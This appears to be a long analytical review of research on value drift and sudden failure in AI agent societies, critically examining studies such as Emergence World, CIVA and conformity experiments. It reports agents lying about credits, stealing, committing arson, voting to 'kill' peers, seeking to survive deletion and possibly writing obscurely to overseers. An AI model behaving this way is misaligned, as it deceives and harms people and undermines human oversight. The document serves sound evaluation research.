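A larger test supports the idea that rewarded memories can mislead agents, but gives no evidence that they do so suddenly. For 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, Shao and colleagues wrote memories in which a questionable action had earned good feedback. The models they tested chose an unsafe action in 71.8 percent of cases on average with these memories, and in none without them. In one case, an agent told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because reassurance had worked before. Telling the models to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced the rate to 51.4 percent.

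### Learning that changes the weights

By contrast, Shao and colleagues found that safety declined gradually when models trained on problems they had generated themselves. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps, tested their safety every 10 steps, and did not report a collapse. The published curves are smoothed, though, which would also make an abrupt drop look gradual.

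The decline was hard to reverse. Additional safety training on one self-trained model raised its share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, which was still below its level before self-training.

Training on deliberately harmful examples can produce a sharper transition. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, also misbehaves in unrelated areas. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarises experiments from 2025 in which models learned the internal directions linked to misalignment within a short span of training steps. This happened across model families and sizes, with fine-tuning that changed the weights only in a very restricted way.

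Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that behaviour changed well after a peak in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training examples push the weights at a given step. They treat the peak as an early warning. A model tested between the peak and the change in behaviour would still look safe, much like a system that has passed a fold but not yet collapsed.

These breaks happen during a training run, which shows that learning in the weights doesn't always look gradual. But the training data were harmful from the first step, so the experiments don't show that harmless experience can build up unnoticed and then cause a sudden change.

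### Must safety vanish in a closed society?

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the more general claim that safety must decay whenever a society of agents learns only from itself. They offer a mathematical argument and examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

The paper represents ideal safe behaviour as a probability distribution π* over everything a model could write. The distance from safety is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π* and the distribution the agents produce. In each round, the agents generate N examples, possibly filter them by their own criteria, and train only on the result. The society is isolated, meaning no new information about π* enters after the start.

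The argument depends on rare safe behaviour dropping out of the training data. If a behaviour appears in any one example with probability p, it is missing from all N examples with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For a type of refusal that appears on average once in 1,000 examples, this probability is 37 percent when N is 1,000 and about 0.005 percent when N is 10,000. Wang and colleagues assume that a behaviour becomes less likely, on average, when the examples contain neither it nor anything similar. It then appears even less often in the next round. Unsafe behaviour may take its place, or the agents may keep only a narrow part of their safe behaviour. Both outcomes increase the divergence.

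The theorem doesn't prove that safety always vanishes, because it starts when the agents have already almost lost some important safe behaviour and doesn't show that every society reaches that stage. The outcome also depends on which behaviours count as similar. If refusing one kind of fraud helps to preserve refusals of every other kind, the examples will usually include at least one such refusal. A further result shows that information about π* can't increase from one round to the next in any isolated system, though it can stay the same. The formal conclusion is therefore that isolated learning "typically" leads to a decline, which is a weaker claim than the subtitle's.

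Few practical systems would meet the isolation condition. For example, a simple program could check every certificate number before the purchasing agent's orders go out and remove orders that fail from the agent's training data. This would bring in outside information about what is safe. Wang and colleagues propose rule-based checks like this as one remedy.

The Moltbook evidence from Wang and colleagues is a selection of discussions. In one, agents embraced an invented religion called Crustafarianism and wrote doctrines for it. In another, they added details to a plan for destroying civilisation. These threads show that agents can go along with one another, but not that the same agents had behaved more safely before. Wang and colleagues also don't show that the agents were retrained on these posts, which their theory requires.

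They also ran two systems based on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds, one that learned through reinforcement learning and one that stored memories, and attacked both with prompts designed to defeat refusals. In the first system, the average harmfulness of the replies rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The second became harmful more slowly but lost more of its truthfulness. Both resisted these attacks poorly from the start, and there was no comparison system with outside feedback, so the results don't establish that isolation caused the decline. Two systems run for 20 rounds are also too little evidence to show that such a decline always happens.

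### Drift that correction leaves behind

Outside feedback also has a weakness, because developers can only correct the drift they detect. Suppose 100 of the company's 1,000 purchasing agents have started to use uncertified mills. Eighty do so openly and 20 enter forged certificate numbers. Each audit finds and replaces 90 percent of the open violators but only 10 percent of the forgers. After two audits, the company has removed 83 percent of the bad agents, but about 16 of the 17 that remain are forgers. If it copies agents with clean audits to expand its fleet, it will copy some forgers too.

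Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, studied this kind of selection in simulated populations of beliefs. Each belief has a test score and a true value, which represents its actual effect. Repeated selection by test score could make deceptive beliefs, which score well but have bad effects, permanent in the population. This was possible even when the correlation between score and true value was 0.8. At this correlation, if both quantities follow a normal distribution, about 9 percent of the beliefs that score one standard deviation above average have a below-average true value.

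Deception fell significantly only when Eicher combined evaluators that improved, tests that adapted, and mutations that introduced variation. The simulation treats beliefs as separate traits that selection can keep or remove. In a language model, correcting open violations might also reduce hidden ones if both have the same cause, or it might teach the model to hide them better. The simulation can't show which is more likely.

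Hidden drift could also make a failure look more sudden than it was. If the company's auditors began to verify certificate numbers with the issuing office, recorded violations would jump, even though the forgers had been behaving the same way for months. To detect such drift earlier, the company could run a second audit by a different method and never use its results to correct or select agents. If the regular audit finds fewer and fewer violations while the second finds more, correction is probably leaving hidden violations in place.

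## Can a group of agents tip when few of its members have changed?

A group can tip when few of its members have changed, if the others follow the majority and the changed ones refuse to. In simulated populations of language models, one stubborn agent among 48 overturned a consensus in one case, while in another it took two thirds of the group. In almost all of these experiments, the researchers introduced the changed agents themselves, so the results show what happens to a group after some members have drifted, but not whether they would drift.

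### Critical mass

When each agent's most likely choice depends on what the others choose, a few agents changing can lead many more to change. The critical mass is the number of members that must change before the rest follow.

Suppose the company runs 100 purchasing agents, and each sees where the others buy before it places an order. Let m be the share of agents that buy from certified mills minus the share that don't, so that m runs from −1 to 1. The chance that an agent chooses a certified mill is

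P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and h is the agent's own bias towards certified mills. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found that this formula fits the behaviour of language models well. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, it gives these values:

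| Share of agents buying from certified mills | Chance that an agent's next order goes to one |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99% |
| 60% | 77% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 0% | 3% |

The share of agents buying from certified mills stays constant where the two columns are equal, at about 99, 40 and 4 percent. If half the agents buy from certified mills, each has a 60 percent chance of doing so next time, so the share grows until it reaches 99 percent. If 30 percent do, the chance is only 23 percent, and the share shrinks to 4 percent. The points at 99 and 4 percent are stable, and the unstable point at 40 percent separates the two outcomes.

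The critical mass depends on whether the changed agents can change back. If 50 of the 100 agents switch to uncertified mills but still respond to their colleagues, the group returns to 99 percent buying from certified mills. Far fewer are enough to tip the group if they switch permanently. With 22 permanent converts, 82 percent of the other 78 agents still buy from certified mills, but with 23, only about 3 percent of the other 77 do. These figures ignore chance fluctuations, which could tip a real group somewhat earlier.

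Replacing the converts afterwards doesn't reverse the shift. If the company replaces all 23 with fresh agents that start out buying from certified mills, the share rises to about 25 percent. That is still below the unstable point, so the fresh agents soon follow the majority too.

The formula also shows how slow drift in every agent could end in a sudden collapse, even if none of them is stubborn. Suppose each agent's own bias h falls slowly from 0.1. An agent with evenly split colleagues would at first choose a certified mill 60 percent of the time, but only 26 percent of the time once h reaches −0.27. At that point, 85 percent of the group's orders still go to certified mills because each agent follows the majority. If h falls slightly further, the good state disappears in a fold bifurcation, and the share drops to less than 1 percent.

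Conformity would hide the drift from anyone who looked only at the orders. The company could detect it by testing agents individually, showing each one a made-up group of colleagues who are evenly split, and recording what it chooses.

### Majorities that override a model's own preference

De Marzo and colleagues tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing positions, from "pro-immigration" and "anti-immigration" to cats and dogs. Each group had 50 agents running on the same model. At each step, one randomly chosen agent received a list of the others' opinions and had to reply with the opinion it supported. It had no memory of earlier steps and didn't see its own previous opinion. The prompt contained no arguments and offered no reward for agreeing.

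The number of agents that began with each option sometimes decided which one the group settled on. Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on self-identification when they began evenly split. When 35 agents began with biological classification, some runs ended in agreement on it and others in agreement on self-identification. When 45 did, nearly every run ended on biological classification. By contrast, when the options were "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the same model always came to favour renewable energy.

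The researchers call a group misaligned if it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. Such a group need not be harmful. A group that usually prefers pizza would count as misaligned if it settled on pasta.

A misaligned state can last only if the pull of the majority outweighs the bias. The group is at rest when m = tanh(β(m + h)). This equation has a second stable solution only if β is greater than 1 and the size of the bias is below

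h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 the limit is 0.27, which is where the purchasing agents' good state disappeared. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell below the limit. The figure was about 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30 percent for GPT-5 mini.

Simulations matched these predictions well. De Marzo and colleagues first estimated β and h from how agents responded to groups of different composition. They then ran ten simulations for each of 20 randomly chosen pairs per model, starting each group with 95 percent of its agents on the side the model disfavoured. Groups generally stayed misaligned when the pair was below the limit and returned to the preferred opinion when it was above.

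The researchers also added stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to groups of 50 ordinary ones. In one example, 35 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion, and the group kept the new opinion after they left. For some opinion pairs, a stubborn minority of less than 10 percent was enough. In another test, the researchers changed the number of stubborn agents step by step without restarting the simulation. The group held its opinion up to a critical number and then flipped abruptly. When the researchers reversed the process, the group flipped back at a different number. On average, the flips happened close to where the theory predicted, although individual cases varied.

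This is a sudden change over time, but value drift doesn't cause it. An ordinary agent has fixed weights and no memory, so it responds to a given list of opinions in the same way before and after the flip, and only the list changes.

The test may also exaggerate how much the group's history affects its current opinion. After each change in the number of stubborn agents, the simulation ran for 50 steps before measurement began. If each step updates one agent, as in the main simulations, each agent had a 36 percent chance of not having reconsidered its opinion by then. Part of the difference between adding and removing stubborn agents could therefore be due to delay. The group that kept its new opinion after the stubborn agents left is better evidence that the new state sustains itself.

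The S-shaped response appeared with all five prompt wordings that De Marzo and colleagues tried, although the wording could move an opinion pair from one side of the limit to the other. Tests with 20 to 500 agents suggested that larger groups are at least as susceptible as smaller ones, because the bias tended to weaken as the list of opinions grew.

It is less clear how far the results apply to agents with a job to do. A purchasing agent would have instructions, prices and certificates in its context as well as a list of the other agents' choices. If the instructions act like a strong bias, the bad state may not exist. Researchers could check this by adding a written rule to the prompt and measuring β and h again.

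### How small can a committed minority be?

Agents have a stronger reason to follow one another if they gain by agreeing. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024). In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent sees only its own last few interactions and isn't told in its prompt that it belongs to a larger population.

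The researchers started with populations that had agreed on one letter, then introduced committed agents that always chose the other. In a population of 48 Llama 3 70B agents, one committed agent (2 percent) was enough to switch the whole population, while Llama 2 70B required as much as 67 percent. Populations of Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the weaker of the two letters without any committed agents.

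For most models, a flip counted only if it happened within 30 rounds. A smaller minority that needed longer to flip the group would have counted as a failure, so the true thresholds could be lower.

People seem to fall between these extremes. According to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), an online experiment with 194 people in ten groups pointed to a critical mass of about 25 percent. *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015) derives a figure of about 10 percent for a standard mathematical version of the naming game, based on the stability of the model's resting points.

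Once a minority exceeds the critical mass, the change can be fast even in a large population. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014) found in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game* that the time to a new consensus grows with the logarithm of the population's size. At that rate, 10,000 agents would need only about twice as long as 100.

The critical mass also depends on which choice the minority promotes. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, calculated the critical mass for every pair of eight emotion words in large populations, using a model that they checked against simulations. When the agents ran on a version of DeepSeek-R1, a committed 3 percent could switch the population from one word to another, but switching it back took more than 63 percent. For another pair, the population switched without any committed agents, and no number of them could switch it back.

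A single percentage therefore can't describe how resistant a population is. Flint and colleagues also found that the critical mass can vary substantially between runs in small populations, so the figures from 24 or 48 agents are uncertain. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), which uses simpler agents with explicit rules, warns that social simulations with language models are still unreliable.

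Two differences matter for value drift. First, the letters and words are equally good, so an agent that switches gives up nothing it was supposed to protect. A purchasing agent that follows its colleagues to an uncertified mill breaks a rule, so it may resist longer. Second, the committed agents follow a fixed program and can't be persuaded. An agent that has drifted because of its notes or context may well drift back when most of its colleagues disagree. In the example with 100 purchasing agents, allowing agents to drift back raises the critical mass from 23 to just over 60.

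### A community whose survival depends on its members

The CIVA simulation bears more directly on whether a group's values can make it collapse. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed 25 GPT-4o agents in a community with three factories. Every day, each agent assesses its situation, exchanges short messages with others and chooses what to do. It needs about one unit of resources a day and starts with about eight. It can work, give resources away, spend resources to create a new resident, propose merging two factories or attack another resident. A successful attack removes the victim and transfers its resources to the attacker. Agents that run out of resources also disappear.

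The researchers set each agent's values with a few sentences in its prompt, based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values. For example, the prompt for an agent "without benevolence" describes it as indifferent to others' needs and focused on its own advantage. This is close to an instruction to exploit other residents, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a value from the effect of being told how to behave.

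The main measure is the average size of the population relative to its starting size:

nAUP = (1/T) Σ Nₜ/N₀

where Nₜ is the number of residents on day t, N₀ is the number at the start and T is the length of the run in days. A community that keeps its original size scores 1. If all 25 residents survive for half the run and then vanish overnight, the score is 0.5. It is also about 0.5 if the population declines steadily to zero over the whole run. The score therefore can't show whether a collapse was sudden.

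Removing benevolence or concern for security from every agent made the population collapse quickly. Emphasising power kept the population low. Removing respect for tradition led to a brief boom, after which the population settled.

Zhang and colleagues gave the same value prompt to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the agents. They report abrupt changes in the score near 25 percent for agents without benevolence and near 75 percent for agents that value power. In their appendix, they put the change for benevolence at about 50 percent instead. For power, they write there that the score is already close to zero at about 50 percent, though the break often comes closer to 75.

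These jumps rest on little data. According to the appendix, this part of the study used 15 agents, not 25, with three runs at each level. Neighbouring levels differ by almost four agents, so a steep but smooth decline would look much the same as a jump. Chance could also produce a jump. If the true collapse rate were 50 percent at two neighbouring levels, the number of collapses in three runs at each would still differ by at least two in 22 percent of such comparisons. A check with another model, Mistral Medium 3, gave similar trends, but these don't show where a threshold lies.

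Even a well-measured threshold here would be a jump between settings, because the agents received their values at the start and kept them throughout.

### Is the threshold built into the rules?

A simulation can also tip because of its rules, whatever its agents value. Han and colleagues' game with eight agents had a minimum number of investors written into it. CIVA has a less obvious candidate in its production rule. A factory with capacity C and n workers produces

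C / (1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6)))

and divides the result equally among them. Zhang and colleagues explain that agents must gather in sufficient numbers to make a factory productive, but must avoid overcrowding it.

With these settings, however, each worker's income falls whenever another joins. A lone worker receives 18 percent of the factory's capacity, each of six workers 8.3 percent, and each of ten 7.7 percent. Total output rises with more workers, but too slowly to offset splitting it among more people. The production rule alone therefore doesn't create a minimum group size below which workers earn less.

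Merging factories is a more likely source of a threshold. If 20 residents work in one merged factory with the three factories' total capacity of 25 units, each receives 1.23 units a day, which is enough to live on. If they are spread evenly over three equal factories, each receives 0.69 units and slowly starves. The actual factories differ in capacity, so the figures would differ too. Residents have to agree to fund a merger, and it either happens or doesn't, so a small loss of cooperation could decide whether the whole community survives.

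Researchers could test this by keeping the factories merged throughout some runs and separate throughout others. If the jump disappears in both versions, it came from the mergers. If it remains, attacks or a lack of sharing are more likely causes.

### How close was the community to collapse?

Zhang and colleagues also examined whether the community has two possible long-term outcomes. They started communities with between 3 and 33 residents and calculated the average change in population by the next day at each population size. They call this curve the drift function, although it describes the number of residents, not their values. The curve crosses zero at a stable high population and at an unstable lower one, below which the community tends to die out.

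The distance between the two crossings indicates how many residents a thriving community can lose before it collapses. Without any value prompts, the distance was 19.0 residents. It fell to 5.4 when half the agents lacked benevolence and to 11.2 when half lacked the desire for power, but rose to 21.4 when half lacked respect for tradition. Judging by the logs, removing the desire for power may have reduced the distance because agents without it insisted so strongly on equality that they had little incentive to expand.

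This analysis is more informative than the jumps in the average score because it tracks how communities develop from different starting points. But it assumes that the number of residents is enough to predict what happens next. Two communities of the same size may have opposite prospects if only one has merged its factories or saved resources, and averaging over them could put the unstable point in the wrong place.

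The researchers also looked for critical slowing down. The correlation between one day's deviation from the average population and the next day's was 0.985 in the original community, 0.993 without benevolence and 0.989 without power. These values imply recovery times of about 66, 142 and 90 days, but the runs lasted at most 100 days, which is too short to measure such slow recovery reliably. A steady rise or fall in population would also produce a correlation close to 1. The comparison is between communities, so it doesn't show that recovery slowed before any one of them collapsed.

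An agent's behaviour can change abruptly without any drift in its values, as one of the published logs shows. An agent without benevolence gave a neighbour a gift and described it as strengthening their alliance. On day 24 it attacked the same neighbour with the message "Sorry, it's just business." To the neighbour, this would look like a sudden betrayal after weeks of cooperation. But the agent had already written about a future attack, planned with another resident, in its notes on the day of the gift, and its value prompt never changed.

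Zhang and colleagues could turn their comparison between communities into a test of drift over time. They could start with 25 benevolent residents and rewrite one resident's prompt every few days until the community collapsed. Other communities would start with the mixes of values that this one reached gradually. If the gradually changed communities survive mixes that the others don't, their earlier cooperation protects them, perhaps through savings or merged factories. Such a community could look healthy well after its members' values had become unable to sustain it in the long term.

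## What did the Emergence World simulations show?

Emergence World, the most widely reported long simulation of its kind, is a simulated town where AI agents live for about two weeks without human direction. Emergence AI, the company that built it, claims that agent societies reach tipping points instead of declining gradually. The published data give this claim little support. In the worlds with the most crime, agents broke the rules from the first day, so there was no long period of good behaviour that could have ended suddenly.

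### A town with rules and the means to break them

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of the town with ten agents each. In each of the first four worlds, a different model controlled all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The fifth world mixed all four models. The map, roles, rules and starting resources were the same in all five worlds, and each run was meant to last 15 days.

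The agents have lasting memories and more than 120 tools. They constantly lose energy and die when it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve grants. The agents can also pass laws or remove an agent if 70 percent approve.

The rules forbid violence, theft, arson and deception, but the agents have working tools for punching, stealing and setting fire to buildings. Akkil and colleagues included these tools to create moral dilemmas. The prompt also gives every agent a need called influence, which it can satisfy by writing good blog posts, getting a proposal accepted, or asserting "social dominance" through physical acts such as punching. This is followed by a warning that violence is criminal. One role description includes the instruction to "take what you can", and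 another includes a recommendation to use physical confrontations. An agent that throws a punch may therefore be choosing between conflicting instructions, with the same priorities it had at the start.

### Survivors and crimes

The crime totals in this table come from Emergence AI's post *EMERGENCE WORLD* and count successful punches, thefts and arson. The last two columns come from the paper, where a model judge checked all 70,489 logged actions for violations. The judge's totals are higher because it also flagged deception, failed attempts and mentions of a crime.

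| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Actions flagged on the first day | Actions flagged in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 51 | 414 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 14 | 1,018 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 23 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 5 | 600 |

The Grok world ended after about four days, and all the GPT-5-mini agents died within seven. Crime alone doesn't explain the deaths, because the GPT-5-mini world had almost no crime, and no agents died in the Gemini world, which had the most.

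The figures for the mixed world are inconsistent. Akkil and colleagues report 352 crimes there, but their breakdown of violations by agent adds up to only 237, even though it includes at least one act of intimidation, which the crime count is supposed to exclude. They also attribute 28 acts of arson to one agent, Flora, in the breakdown and 56 elsewhere in the paper. Errors like these are too small to explain the broad differences between worlds, but they make finer comparisons less certain.

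### Does any world show slow drift and then a break?

In the Grok world, one agent punched another within hours of the start, and the victim hit back at once. By the end of the first day, five agents had broken the rules. Slow drift followed by sudden failure would instead appear as a long stretch with few violations and then a sharp, lasting rise.

Akkil and colleagues report that crime in the Gemini world accumulated at a nearly constant rate. SAN's news report *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* instead describes minor violations that led to an "exponential spike". The daily flags don't perfectly fit either description. They averaged 37 a day over the first eight dates and 80 a day over the last nine, so violations became more frequent, but the counts varied widely from day to day and there was no single point where good behaviour ended.

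The mixed world comes closer to a sudden failure. The judge flagged about 14 actions a day over the first five dates, 36 a day over the next five, and then 162 on April 8. But the count fell to 44 on April 9, and it should have stayed high if the community had tipped into a lasting bad state. The scoring may also explain part of the spike. If one agent burns down the library and four others write about it in their diaries, the judge may flag all five.

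Crime in the mixed world then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may have reached saturation or the agents may have begun to restrain one another. The deaths of agents may be a simpler explanation, since Emergence AI's post reports that the curve flattened when seven of the ten died. Two agents, Flora and Mira, had committed 91 percent of the violations in the agent-by-agent breakdown, and Mira later cast the deciding vote for her own removal. If the main offenders were among the dead, crime would have fallen even if no survivor had changed. A chart of crimes per living agent, with the date of each death, would show whether this happened.

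Claude's world had no crime, but its agents became less honest late in the run. The judge flagged no actions in the first nine days, then 29 in the last eight. Akkil and colleagues checked these against the record of credits. In 18 cases, an agent with unspent credits had told others that it had none left and would shut down unless they sent it one. The other 11 were part of two experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how others would react.

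Of the study's results, this one comes closest to a long clean record followed by rule-breaking, but it is based on very few events. An agent that sent the same lie to five others received five flags, and Akkil and colleagues estimate that the 29 flags represent about six episodes. If six independent episodes were equally likely to fall on any of the 17 dates, the chance of all six falling on the last eight dates would be about 1 percent. But the episodes were probably not independent, since one successful lie could prompt another. With only three independent events, the chance rises to about 10 percent. Credits may also have become scarcer in the second week, which would give agents a stronger motive to lie even if their priorities hadn't changed. The researchers could check this by comparing the agents' balances before and after the first lie.

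Akkil and colleagues point out that Claude's world had more verified deception than any other, but the Grok world had roughly the same daily rate as Claude's, with 4 verified cases in about four days.

### Why did whole populations die?

Emergence AI writes that coordination in its simulated societies either emerges fully or "collapses instantly". The energy rule could produce such a collapse without any feedback between agents. Suppose a full charge lasts a day and a half and one credit buys a complete recharge. An agent that starts fully charged with three credits and never earns another would live for six days. Ten such agents would all survive for about six days and then die at almost the same time. Energy here declines steadily past a fixed threshold, as values did in the case described earlier.

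The GPT-5-mini world fits this explanation well, because its agents failed through lack of competence. They didn't take the actions they needed to survive, and they never cast a vote, although some made proposals. The Grok agents may have starved because they spent their time fighting, or they may have been unable to manage their energy anyway. Stealing doesn't solve the problem for the group, because it only moves credits from one agent to another. Akkil and colleagues could separate the two explanations by rerunning the Grok world without the tools for violence, theft and arson. If the agents still died on the fourth day, that would rule out crime as the cause.

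The paper's claim that outcomes cluster at a few distinct "attractors", or stable end states, has another weakness. The researchers gave each of the five worlds a different label, from "stability" to "complexity", so no two worlds form a cluster. Their definitions also overlap. They define collapse as fewer than half of the starting agents still operating, which would include the mixed world, with three survivors, and the GPT-5-mini world, with none. Yet they classify the GPT-5-mini world as dysfunction, which they define as requiring an intact population.

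### Normative drift in the mixed world

The study's most discussed finding concerns agents whose behaviour depended on their company. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct partly follows the norms of the agents around it. They compare how often each model broke the rules in the mixed world and in its own world:

| Model | Violations per 100 actions, own world | Violations per 100 actions, mixed world |
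|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

Two of the ten agents in the mixed world ran on Claude. Lovely never broke a rule, and Kade broke rules three times in 4,122 actions, all on day 10. Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice before Kade threatened her and then stole credits from her twice. Emergence AI's post describes the Claude agents as having adopted intimidation and theft, though only Kade did either.

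It is doubtful that this was drift. No agent in the all-Claude world committed arson, so Kade never faced the same provocation there. A Claude agent might have retaliated just as readily on the first day if someone had burned down its home. Even without that difference, comparing Kade's record alone across the two worlds would provide only weak evidence. Kade took 1,826 actions in the all-Claude world. If violations occurred independently at the mixed-world rate, an agent would have about a 26 percent chance of taking that many actions without one. The evidence is even weaker because all three violations came from a single quarrel.

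The researchers could test for drift by saving Kade's state just before the retaliation, then staging the same fire for copies of Kade and for fresh Claude agents. If ten days in a violent town had changed Kade's priorities, the copies should retaliate more often than the fresh agents. The fresh agents would need a short factual account of the earlier fires, because without it they would be reacting to a smaller provocation.

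The drop in Grok's violations is much larger, and Akkil and colleagues attribute it to a "low-violation majority" around the Grok agents. In the same section, they also write that the Claude agents lived among a "high-violation majority". "Low-violation" fits their data better, because two of the ten agents committed nearly all the violations.

Grok's roles may also explain its improvement in the mixed world, where it controlled only the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. In its own world it also controlled the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, who were among the first to fight, so its rate of 4.6 there includes those extra roles. Akkil and colleagues argue that the model matters more than the role, because the risk researcher broke the rules in 3.6 percent of its actions under Grok and 0.07 percent under Claude. That comparison supports a difference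 between models, but it doesn't show how much of Grok's improvement came from its neighbours. Measuring that would require comparing the same three roles in both worlds over the same first days.

Agents running on the same model also differed widely. Among three Gemini agents in the mixed world, Flora broke the rules in 7.8 percent of her actions, Mira in 3.1 percent and the mediator, Anchor, in 0.6 percent. This range is far wider than the 1.1-point gap between Gemini's two worlds, so the gap could easily reflect the roles Gemini received or how one or two relationships developed.

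### Was the outcome visible within a week?

Akkil and colleagues found that the crime curves separated within the first week, and they conclude that a society's long-term outcome may be predictable from its first days. In its post, Emergence AI draws nearly the opposite lesson, warning that monitoring may be too slow to catch a society before it reaches the point of no return.

Five curves don't support either conclusion. By the end of the first week, two of the five populations had already died out or were about to, which left little to predict in those worlds. In the others, early violations did not predict survival well. After seven dates, the judge had flagged 249 actions in the Gemini world and 127 in the mixed world, but all of the Gemini world's agents survived, while seven in the mixed world died. A proper test would use some runs to choose a forecasting rule and then apply it to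 new ones.

The differences between the worlds also appeared early, which counts against slow drift as their main cause. The Grok, Gemini and mixed worlds had flagged actions on the first day, when the agents had had little time to drift. Each model's starting behaviour seems to have mattered a great deal, even if later events amplified it.

### How far can anyone generalise from these runs?

The researchers ran each configuration "several times" but published one "representative run" of each. They report that the general pattern stayed the same across runs, though exact numbers varied. They don't say how many runs they did, how widely the results ranged or how they chose the representative runs. The ten agents in a world also react to one another, so ten deaths in the Grok world are closer to one observation than to ten independent ones.

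Akkil and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They make no statistical claims about which model is better and present their observations as illustrations, not as evidence of cause and effect. They also note that they used cheaper models instead of each developer's best, and that counts of crimes and votes are imperfect measures of social order. Two other details make the models harder to compare. The Grok version was a non-reasoning one, and newer models that reason before acting resisted inherited drift better in the trading experiments described earlier. The prompt also told each agent which model it was running on, so an agent might have acted out descriptions of that model from its training text.

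Outsiders could check several of these points with the complete logs. Akkil and colleagues write that they release logs of the representative runs, but in June 2026 Emergence AI's GitHub page for the project, *Emergence World*, still listed the full record of tool calls as "coming soon".

The company also has a commercial interest in the findings. It sells AI agent systems, and it concludes in its post that future agents need "formally verified safety architectures", which use mathematical proof to guarantee that software obeys certain rules. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, discussed the study and the need for such safeguards in an interview with Mishra for the business news site Verdict. The commercial interest is a good reason to want the unpublished runs, though it doesn't make the data wrong. The advice is also sensible whether or not agents drift, because a program that blocks the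 arson tool will prevent fires on day 1 as well as on day 12.

### Staged shocks in Emergence World 2

In September 2026, the company released results from a second simulation, which ran seven worlds for 16 days. This time the researchers staged shocks, including phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that agents accepted false information from one another without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When the agents believed humans might end the experiment, they looked for ways to survive deletion.

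A Bulgarian news report, *Нова притеснителна симулация* ("A New Worrying Simulation", 2026), adds that the shocks came after the worlds had developed for some time. One was a false claim that human lawmakers were preparing to shut the agents' world down. The all-Grok world again ended on the fourth day, when its agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. The similar ending in both editions suggests that this collapse is repeatable, and fits the idea that the energy supply determines when it happens.

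The agents' language also changed. Those running on GPT-5.5 shortened their messages and dropped grammar, while those running on Gemini 3.5 Flash became wordy and full of jargon. Nitta takes this as clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent, but people who work together also develop abbreviations and jargon without meaning to hide anything. Intent would be easier to establish if the agents wrote obscurely only when they thought humans were watching.

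Because the researchers know when each shock happened, they can measure how the agents respond and whether they recover. Slower recovery later in a run would suggest that the society was losing stability, as with the misleading note given to copies of the purchasing agent. The first simulation had no planned shocks.

But a shock also makes it harder to attribute a later failure to gradual drift. If agents vote to kill a colleague after reading false accusations, the accusations alone may be enough to cause the vote, and the same agents might have voted the same way on the first day. A comparison with the first Emergence World can't settle this, because the second also used newer models. The company would need several runs of the same world with the shock on day 2, several with it on day 12 and several with no shock. If the day-12 worlds broke down much more often than the day-2 worlds, and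 the undisturbed worlds stayed stable, the time before the shock would have made the agents more vulnerable. Researchers would still have to find out whether the agents' values had drifted or their supplies had run low.

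## How are drift and sudden failure measured?

To show that drift led to a sudden failure, researchers need to measure the agent's priorities throughout the run and separately identify when its behaviour became unacceptable. If both measurements come from the same score, a peculiarity of that score can look like drift, sudden failure or both. Researchers can measure priorities with questionnaires, choices between conflicting values, or the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs. To find failures, they mostly use model judges or programs that check logged actions against the facts.

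### Questionnaires and choices

A model's answers to a questionnaire can be very consistent and still be a poor guide to its behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about things language models do, such as refusing ambiguous requests or adding disclaimers. Each model answered every question 30 times. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them.

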